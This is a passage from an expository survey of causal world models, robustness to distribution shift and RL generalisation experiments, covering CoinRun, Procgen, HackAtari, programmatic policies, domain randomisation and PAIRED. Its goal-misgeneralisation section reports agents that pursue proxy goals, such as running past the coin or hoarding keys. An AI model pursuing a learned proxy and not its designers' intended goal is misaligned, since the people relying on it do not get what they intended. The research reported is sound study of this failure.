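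A similar search that starts from dry weather gives 10%. Since the two figures differ, rain must affect the floor. If the wet floor caused the rain instead, forcing the weather to change would make no difference to the floor, and the two figures would be equal. The observer can then work backwards to whatever affects the rain. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a forum post, gives the intuition that to control the utility, an agent has to take account of the utility's causes, then of the causes of those causes, and so on.

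The observer can locate the flip less precisely when the robot is imperfect. A robot that may lose up to 0.21 points can take the wrong route whenever w is within 0.02 of 3/7, so the flip could come anywhere between m = 0.68 and m = 0.75. The observer's estimate would then lie between 57% and 63%. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and recovered the causal models from the agents' choices.

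Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risks and moves to a new ward. The patients there have all received a treatment that, with some randomness, cures certain diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot experiment by making random decisions. To keep making good decisions under many such changes, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor would need the same knowledge.

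This puts a further limit on domain adaptation. Records may show exactly how often a disease and a symptom occur together without showing which causes which. An algorithm with only those records can't guarantee low regret under changes to both the disease and the symptom unless it makes extra assumptions. Unlabelled patients from the new ward can help in principle, because if the disease causes the symptom, a change in how common the disease is will also change how common the symptom is.

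The theorem concerns the information contained in a policy. It doesn't show that the agent consults a causal model when it acts, since a huge table listing the best route for every shift would also satisfy it. It also doesn't imply that engineers should build the causal diagram into the agent. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph had no direct effect on out-of-distribution error when the models could observe everything. It helped when they could observe only part of the environment, and when the layout changed.

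### How far the result reaches

The theorem makes a strong assumption, that the agent does well under every mixture. A robot that only has to cope with rain and no rain needs to know only whether the chance of a wet floor is above or below 3/7 in each case. It could wrongly believe that the floor is wet on 90% of rainy days and still choose perfectly. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, but less.

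The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed. They point out that this makes the result stronger in one respect. An agent that copes with a shift it hasn't been told about could cope equally well after being told, by ignoring the information, so it must know at least as much. But a robot with a perfect causal model may still not know whether today's floor is wet. Without a cue or a test, no policy, even a randomised one, keeps regret below about 2.6 points on both wet and dry floors. In that case, the theorem's conclusion about small regret doesn't apply, because no agent achieves it.

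In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that must work out from experience what has changed. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach that state with different memories. A robot that scores within 1 point of the best route on either floor must go fast on at least 78% of dry trips and at most 17% of wet ones. If the fork between the routes looks the same in both cases, only the robot's memory, perhaps of an earlier test, can account for the difference.

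Richens and Everitt also assume that the decision doesn't change anything in the environment that affects the utility. This fits a program that labels images, but it excludes most control problems. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to decisions that do have such effects. One of their examples, from the workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, is a sprinkler that is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for running. The workshop paper's method requires knowledge of the decision's direct effects, here how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and an agent that chooses optimally under every mixture. It can then recover how the chance of rain depends on the month.

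### New goals instead of new conditions

An agent may also need a world model to pursue many goals in an environment that never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that observes the full state and can eventually reach any state from any other. They assume that, for every goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that its policy then determines every transition probability P to within

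√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose the true chance of a slip is 40% and δ is 5%. Competence at goals of 20 steps determines that chance to within 16 percentage points, and competence at goals of 200 steps determines it to within 5. The proof uses either-or goals. For example, the robot might have to commit in advance to slipping at most k times in 100 fast trips or to slipping more than k times. A competent robot changes its choice when k is near 40, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the slip rate.

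The theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only goals about the next step. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals but whose policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also tested agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model was still low and fell as the agents got better at longer goals.

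An agent needs less causal knowledge to handle new goals than to handle new conditions. Suppose a wet floor and a lit warning lamp always appear together after a pipe bursts. To plan for any goal, a robot only has to predict that it will find both. If someone unscrews the lamp, the robot also needs to know that the lamp doesn't affect whether the floor is wet.

### Average performance and partial models

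Real agents rarely do well at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone, it cannot meet any useful guarantee that applies uniformly to goals of unlimited length. Small shortfalls can multiply. For example, an agent that succeeds at a step 99% as often as the best agent would complete 500 such steps in a row less than 1% as often.

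They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. With a true slip rate of 40%, a failure rate of 5% and goals of 20 steps, their bound on the error is 4 percentage points, compared with the 16 above. A model of only some transitions can be enough, because a long task often depends on a few crucial steps, such as logging in to a website. But the certification algorithm checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so someone who doesn't yet know how the new conditions behave cannot use it.

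Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses averages instead of the worst case. Low average regret on a set of either-or goals is enough to recover the transition probabilities with low average error, even if the agent chooses partly at random. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 2%, the average error is at most about 5 percentage points. This can be a weak guarantee because the average includes every conceivable transition. In an environment with 20 states, a model that sets every probability to zero is also off by only 5 points on average.

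Nayebi also proves that when agents see only part of the state, their memory must separate histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions. The hidden dynamics can't necessarily be recovered from such an agent, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

None of these extensions allows new variables or states to be added. They therefore don't cover the forklift that appears in a familiar corridor unless the model already had a variable or state to represent it, and an agent could satisfy all of these theorems without having learned anything about forklifts.

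### Two tyres and one slip

Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action has the same effect as setting it from outside, an agent with low average regret must know approximately what interventions do, meaning what tends to happen after each action. But Nayebi proves that even perfect knowledge of interventions does not, in general, determine counterfactuals, such as what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

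Suppose the robot can fit tyre A or tyre B before each trip. On each trip the floor is randomly rough or smooth, with equal probability, and the robot can't observe which. Consider two structural causal models of when the robot slips. In the first, both tyres slip on smooth floors and grip on rough ones. In the second, tyre A slips only on smooth floors and tyre B slips only on rough ones.

Each tyre slips half the time in both models. The two models predict the same results even if the robot runs a million trips with each tyre, or chooses between them by any rule. Suppose the robot fits tyre A and slips. Under the first model, it would certainly have slipped with tyre B too, and under the second it certainly would not have. Other models give every probability in between. In the aspirin example, the trial narrowed the range of possible answers, but here the experiments do not narrow it at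 all.

Each trip shows the result for only one tyre. To answer the counterfactual question, the robot needs to know how the two tyres' results on the same trip are related, and it cannot learn this from each tyre's success rate alone. It could answer if it could see the hidden condition, or if the condition lasted long enough to try the other tyre on the same floor. It could also answer if nothing happened by chance, because the rule that predicts each action's result would then predict what the other tyre would have done.

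While conditions stay the same, either tyre is an equally good next choice under both models. A robot can therefore have zero regret with the wrong model, so good performance does not require it to learn which model is right.

A shift in the hidden condition changes this. If 90% of floors become smooth, both tyres slip 90% of the time in the first model, so changing tyres is pointless. In the second model, tyre A slips 90% of the time and tyre B only 10%, so the robot should switch to tyre B. To keep regret low under such shifts, an agent must know how each tyre responds to the floor, and it needs the same knowledge to answer the counterfactual. Whether robustness requires this knowledge therefore depends on whether the shifts affect the hidden causes that the experiments treated as chance.

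### When a causal model adapts faster

Two models that fit the old conditions equally well may adapt to a shift at different speeds. In 2020 Bengio and colleagues conjectured that the model whose arrows point from cause to effect adapts fastest, because a shift usually changes only a few mechanisms and leaves the rest of the model valid. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, found that this holds for only some shifts.

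A cause and its effect can be modelled in two ways. The causal model stores the probabilities of the cause, and of the effect given the cause. The anticausal model stores the probabilities of the effect, and of the cause given the effect. Both start with a perfect fit and then learn from new examples by small corrections. A standard bound on this kind of learning suggests that its speed depends mainly on how far the stored numbers have to move.

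Suppose it rains on 20% of days and the lobby floor behaves as before. If it starts to rain on half of all days, only one number in the causal model has to change, compared with three in the anticausal model: the share of wet floors rises from 20% to 35%, the chance that a wet floor means rain rises from 60% to 86%, and the chance that a dry floor means rain rises from 10% to 31%. The table shows how far each model has to move for this shift and two others, measured as the sum of the squared changes in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)).

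| Shift | Causal model | Anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| Rain on 50% of days | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 30% of floors wet, whatever the weather | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% of floors wet, whatever the weather | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Le Priol and colleagues prove that when the shift changes the cause, the anticausal model must move at least K times as far as the causal model to adapt, where K is the number of values each variable can take. When the shift changes the effect, either model can have the shorter distance to move, as the last two rows show.

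In experiments with 20 values, when the original probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after a change to the cause, and the anticausal model adapted faster, by a smaller margin, after a change to the effect. With sparser probabilities, the causal model had only a slight advantage after a change to the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after a change to the effect. These results cover only two variables, but they suggest that a causal model speeds up adaptation mainly when the shift changes the causes and leaves the mechanisms downstream intact.

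### Planning when the change is unknown

An agent with a causal model can also infer what has changed in its environment. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) represent each possible shift as an intervention on a particular mechanism. The agent keeps a probability for every combination of state and intervention, and updates these probabilities after each action and observation. These possibilities specify which part of the environment has changed, unlike those in the epistemic POMDP.

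Their example is a delivery rover that moves to a place with different friction, visibility or mechanical stress. Suppose the rover starts slipping in a lobby, and a wet floor and worn tyres are equally likely causes. Either one would make it slip on 40% of its trips through the lobby, so another slip there wouldn't help it identify the cause. On a dry ramp, it would slip 40% of the time with worn tyres and 5% of the time with good ones. One slip on the ramp would therefore raise the probability of worn tyres from 50% to 89%, and the rover could go for repairs instead of looking for a drier route.

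Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that for a limited number of steps, the value of the best plan is a piecewise linear and convex function of the agent's probabilities. In the example of the robot with two routes, if b is the probability of a wet floor, going fast is worth 8.5 − 10.5b, going slow is worth 4, and testing first is worth 7.5 − 4.5b. Each plan's value is a straight line, and the value of the best plan follows whichever line is highest, bending where the best plan changes from going fast to testing first, and again where it changes to going slow. Existing planning algorithms rely on this shape, so they still apply when the shift is unknown, although large problems still take a lot of computation to solve.

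An agent can't always identify the shift from observations. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that begins to land heads 75% of the time. Something may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. The two shifts are indistinguishable as long as the underlying coin is fair. If the underlying coin landed heads 90% of the time, however, the first shift would produce 95% heads and the second 55%.

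The framework also requires a causal model of the original environment and a set of possible interventions, each with a starting probability. As with the epistemic POMDP's prior, this set may omit the real change. For example, a rover with worn tyres may become confident in a wrong explanation if the set does not include tyre wear.

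## Simulation experiments: how trained agents fail in held-out environments

The theorems above state what an agent needs to perform well under a shift, but not whether ordinary training produces agents that meet those requirements. Researchers have mostly studied this in video games and other simulators, where they can change one thing at a time and run an agent thousands of times.

### Training levels and test levels

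For a long time, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on their training levels, so an agent that had memorised those levels could score as well as one that had learned to play. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) separated training from testing with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and the only reward is a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. As in Procgen, a program builds each level from a seed, so it can produce a practically unlimited number of levels.

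Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on a new level in every episode, about 2 million levels in total. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, none of them on the test levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, training | Simple network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
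|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every time | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but failed on a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network's gap between training and new levels shrank from 33 percentage points to 2. The simple network still had a gap of 12 points, and it also did worse on its training levels than it had with 100.

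The number of levels an agent needs depends on the game. In a set of random mazes, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, training on more levels also raised the score on the training levels, from 10.4 points with 1,600 levels to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a larger set contains more easy levels where an agent can learn general skills.

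*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) then extended the same design to 16 games, in a benchmark called Procgen. Its generators vary each level's layout and artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear. The usual training set of 200 levels is small judging by the CoinRun curve, so a large gap between training and test performance is to be expected.

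The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so the gap does not measure how an agent handles changes that the generator cannot make. CoinRun's generator has about 4 billion seeds, and all of them put the coin at the right-hand end. An agent that looks for the coin would get the same score on every level as one that simply runs to the right.

### Moving the coin

The deeper network's 98% success rate on unseen levels was therefore compatible with either goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) investigated which goal agents learn by training an agent with the coin in its usual place, then testing it with the coin at random reachable places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, a clear case of goal misgeneralisation.

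This failure can be hard to see from the test score alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A coin often lies on the way to the right-hand end, so an agent can collect it without looking for it.

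Because the coin is usually next to a wall, the agent could have learned either to run to the right or to head for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its policy had learned to run to the right. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, had instead learned to value the wall. It gave the highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

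In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only the chests bring a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it had no use for half of them. Even in training, the learned goal of collecting keys had differed from the intended goal of opening chests, but pursuing keys was a good way to get reward while they were scarce.

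A little variety in training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test. The incentive to seek the coin was small, because if an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it about half the time, it would miss the reward in only about 1% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect in agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level, which learned to find coins anywhere.

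The amount of variation needed in training is not standard, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear in a gradually larger region around that corner. The agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to vary because they already knew which two goals the agent might confuse.

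### What predicts the goal an agent learns

When several goals fit the training equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in this case. Brown and Young (2026) studied the question on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and found that shape usually mattered more.

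Brown and Young also trained agents to move through mazes to a goal object, which had one of three colours and one of four shapes. They trained one agent for each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of it on a second goal, which gave 108 agents in all. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The objects included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal, and each agent was tested on 276 different pairs for 100 episodes per pair. In most pairs, training had given the agents no reason to prefer one object over the other.

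The agents nevertheless had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young used each agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for that agent, much like a chess rating. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score.

These preferences depended on earlier goals as well as the most recent one. An agent that had learned to reach red crosses and then black rings still valued redness and crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature. Crosses had the most influence on preferences and the colour black had the least.

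Brown and Young built a simple model that reproduces much of this. It represents an agent by ten numbers, w, that measure how much it values each feature. An object's value is φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and the matrix S describes how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much that learning carries over to other features. Training on a goal makes the smallest change to w that raises the goal's value to a fixed level.

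Suppose the level is 4, the agent learns about all features equally fast and there is no spillover. Training on a red cross then gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red plus sign, the object already has a value of 2 from its colour, so red and plus each gain 1 of the missing 2 points.

| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
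| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The third row shows all the effects described above: cross keeps its value, red gains value, and plus gets only half the value it would have had if the agent had trained on it from scratch. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are e to the power of the difference in their values. Given a blue cross and a blue plus sign, an agent with this history would therefore choose the cross about 2.7 times as often as the plus sign, even though its latest goal was a plus sign.

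Brown and Young also included agents that had trained alongside a distracting second object, which gave them 298 agents to compare with the model. With one set of 57 fitted parameters, the model predicted the agents' choices better than a version that used only the last goal. A model fitted only to agents with one goal also did well on agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the goals was nearly as accurate, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

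These results warrant caution because they come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one run per training history, and because they disagree with the yellow gem experiment. Brown and Young link the importance of shape to the biases of image-processing networks, but in the earlier maze the same broad class of network favoured colour. The ranking of features probably has to be measured again for each new set-up, even if the way training history builds on that ranking turns out to be more general.

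### Atari games made easier

A drop in score after a change is hard to interpret if the change also made the task harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore changed Atari games in ways that made them easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory. For example, it can stop the traffic in a road-crossing game or recolour a boxer.

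They tested agents that had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, without letting them learn further. They also recruited people online, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and a changed version for another 15. The final data covered 128 people and 15 games. The table gives some average scores before and after the change. PPO, a standard algorithm, was typical of the agents, while IMPALA, which uses a more complex network, was the most robust of the pixel-based agents overall.

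| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Boxing: player's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
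| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in one and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15, and the other pixel-based algorithms did worse. But IMPALA's average over a wider set of changed games stayed above the level of expert human players, partly because it scored very high in some of them.

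Blüml and colleagues attribute these failures to shortcuts, cues that correlate with the right action in training but are not the reason it is right. The evidence is clearest in Pong. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball, and earlier work had found that agents relied on the paddle. Heat maps of what influenced an agent's choices had not revealed this, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly. Holding the opponent still, an intervention in Pearl's sense, breaks the link between paddle and ball, and the PPO agent goes from winning easily to losing badly.

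In other games, the same drop could have a different cause. A network that has only ever controlled a white boxer may fail to recognise a red one. In Kangaroo, where the player is supposed to reach her joey, agents had learned to earn points by fighting enemies, so little of what they had learned was useful once the enemies were removed. All of these are failures to generalise, but only some show that the agent had been using a misleading cue.

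Agents that received descriptions of on-screen objects, such as their positions and sizes, were almost unaffected by colour changes. The best of them lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. They still struggled badly when the rules or the movement of objects changed, and none scored any points in the version of Kangaroo without enemies.

The human and agent scores in the table are less comparable than they look. People played the changed game after at least 25 minutes with the original and could keep learning throughout the 15 minutes they spent on it, while the agents could not learn at all. The human scores therefore include adaptation and don't measure how well people played in the first few seconds. They do show that beginners could play the changed games, which was the main thing the comparison was meant to check. The beginners' skill was modest, though. In Pong they lost heavily both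 before and after the change, and after it they scored only 3 points more than PPO.

### Neural networks against programs

If neural networks pick up shortcuts so easily, a different kind of policy might generalise better, such as a short program with rules like "if the car is near the middle of the track, accelerate by this formula". *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a neural policy crashed significantly more often than programs did on race tracks not used in training. Several other studies reported similar advantages for programs.

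Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs crashed less because they drove more slowly. To test this, they changed the reward that the networks trained on, which was

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|.

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. When the car points straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|), so going faster increases the reward only while the car is within a distance β of the centre. The earlier experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues cut it to 0.5, and the networks learned to drive more cautiously. The table compares lap times in minutes and seconds, and the percentages are the share of cautious networks that managed the new track.

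| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

The percentages leave out networks that never learned to complete their training track. Only 13 of 30 networks learned to complete G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 learned to complete Aalborg, so the two perfect results come from only four networks. The cautious reward made good generalisation possible but not reliable. It also added 23 seconds to each lap on G-Track-1, much as the robot scores fewer points when it takes the slow route on a dry floor.

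The programs and one of the networks in the original comparison also received different inputs in Karel, a grid world in which a simulated robot moves around and handles markers. The programs could read only a few facts, such as whether the square ahead was clear, while the network saw the entire grid. That network solved some tasks perfectly on small grids but scored almost nothing on grids of 100 by 100 squares. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same few facts as the programs, plus its own last action. It got a perfect score on the large grids in four of the five tasks, including two that the programs had not mastered. In the fifth, both the network and the programs fell to almost zero. These results fit Mustakim and Lehnert's theory, in which an agent that distinguishes fewer situations can generalise further.

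*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (ICML 2026) concludes that neural policies can match or exceed programs in both of these settings and in a parking task. A type of policy can generalise only if it can express a solution that works in the new conditions and the training method can find that solution. In these tasks, both programs and networks could express one, but the networks' rewards and inputs made it hard to find. In the original comparisons, this was mistaken for a weakness of networks themselves.

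The corrected comparison is also biased, because Rajabpour and colleagues already knew how the networks had failed. The networks were not trained on the new tracks, but their designers knew that slower driving would help there, which someone preparing a car for unknown roads would have to guess. Programs may still have an advantage in tasks that need a structure such as a stack, a kind of memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. Rajabpour and colleagues propose building tests around such tasks.

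### Planning with a learned world model

All the agents so far chose actions directly from what they observed. An agent with a world model can instead try out actions in the model before it moves. Since the laws of motion don't depend on the colour of the background, such an agent might hold up better when only appearances change.

In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The world model's encoder compresses the camera image into a list of numbers, and another part of the model predicts how each action will change those numbers. A planner compares many possible action sequences, carries out the start of the one with the best predicted result, and plans again.

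With nothing changed, two of the tested models, LeWM and PLDM, each succeeded in 50.8% of attempts. A new background colour reduced both to 6%. Their success rates fell to 12% and 8% respectively when the agent's marker changed colour, and to 12% and 14% when the block changed shape. DINO-WM, which uses an encoder pretrained on other images, started at just 20%. It lost only 2 percentage points when the marker or the block changed colour, but a new background halved its success rate. PLDM did as well as before when the marker changed shape.

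A new background doesn't change the physics, so a correct model of the motion would still be correct. Success probably drops there because the encoder misreads the image and the planner then makes a reasonable plan for the wrong situation. A new block shape, however, can change how the block moves when pushed. The success rates don't separate errors of perception from errors of prediction, but they do show that a world model doesn't protect an agent that cannot work out which state it is in. Richens and Everitt's guarantee for agents with a good causal model similarly assumes that the agent knows what has changed.

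Maes and colleagues also checked whether the model's prediction errors could explain which plans failed. They ran LeWM and PLDM in situations progressively less like the training data. The errors grew, but at every stage the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. An agent that stopped to ask for help whenever its predictions were poor would therefore interrupt many plans that would have worked and continue many that would fail.

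## Experiments with more varied training, in simulation and on real robots

Moving the coin in a few of CoinRun's training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it. Robot designers use the same approach more broadly. Because they often can't say exactly how a simulator differs from the real world, they vary many of its features at once.

### Randomising the simulator

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses which features of the simulator to vary, such as friction, the weight of an object or the colour of the walls, and sets a range for each. At the start of every episode, the program draws new values from those ranges. The designer trains one policy on all the resulting environments, then transfers it to the real robot, usually without further training.

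The ranges can determine what the policy learns. Suppose the simulator draws the slip rate on the fast route uniformly between 5% and some upper limit, and the robot cannot observe it. With a limit of 30%, the average slip rate is 17.5% and the fast route is worth 4.75 points, so the robot learns to go fast on every floor. With a limit of 40%, the fast route is worth 3.25 points on average and the robot learns to go slow everywhere, even on the driest floors. The switch comes at a limit of 35%. (A policy that infers the slip rate during use can avoid this compromise.)

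The usual reference for the method is Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They list several earlier uses, including a drone that learned in simulation to avoid collisions. They trained an object detector, not a policy, to locate an object on a table from one webcam image.

All the detector's training images of the table came from a simple, unrealistic renderer. For each image, the program gave every surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. It also varied the lights, added up to ten distracting objects, and moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm. Tobin and colleagues hoped that with enough variation, the network would treat the real world as one more variation. The average error on 480 real images was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. This was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects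 in clutter. The height of the table never varied, so the experiment doesn't show how the detector would do with a different table.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Setting the ranges by hand takes a lot of trial and error. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI automated this step. They trained a five-fingered robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Existing software computed the moves that would solve the cube, so the policy only had to learn how to carry them out, by rotating the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top.

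Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, starts with a single value for each parameter, based on measurements of the real robot. It then regularly picks one parameter at random, sets it to one end of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. After enough of these tests, it averages the results for that end. It moves the end outwards by a fixed step if the average is above an upper threshold, and back in if the average is below a lower one. Conditions therefore get harder only as the policy learns to cope with them. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

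The clearest comparison between automatic and hand-picked ranges comes from a simpler task, in which the hand turned a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. Two policies trained for about 14 days each with the same settings apart from the ranges. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, by geometric mean. In simulation, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the one with automatic ranges 40.5. Over 10 trials each on the real hand, the policy with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 successes and the one with automatic ranges 13.3. This difference did not show up in simulation, partly because the simulated test used the hand-picked ranges. An older policy averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand before the team modified the hardware, but only 4.0 afterwards.

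Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube from camera images. Without it, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, about what random guessing would give. With it, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

For the cube itself, each policy made 10 attempts at a sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips. This is close to the hardest possible case, as almost every cube can be solved with fewer rotations. The table shows how many of the 43 steps the hand completed on average, and how often it finished half the sequence and all of it.

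| Training | Sensing of the cube's faces | Average steps | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, best policy | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, best policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

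The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the effect of the ranges, because the later policies also trained for much longer and on more computers. The whole project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The team also disturbed the real hand in ways the training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, strapped some of its fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several rotations and flips under each condition, but the team did not measure how often it failed.

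### An adversary that designs the training

Drawing training environments from a wide range helps little if most of them teach the agent nothing. For example, blocks placed at random on a grid rarely form a maze. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) therefore had a second learning program, the adversary, choose where to put the blocks, the goal and the agent.

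Rewarding the adversary whenever the agent fails resembles worst-case optimisation, but it lets the adversary wall in the goal. No policy can then reach the goal, so the agent learns nothing from the attempt.

In a method called PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues instead reward the adversary for the agent's regret. An impossible maze produces no regret, because even the best policy would fail. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score in each maze, which is usually unknown, so they train another agent, the antagonist, to help estimate the regret. Both agents attempt the same maze several times, and the estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the main agent's average score.

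Suppose a failure scores 0, a quick success scores close to 1, and the adversary can choose from four mazes.

| Maze | Main agent's average | Antagonist's best | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wall with one gap | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Long winding maze | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

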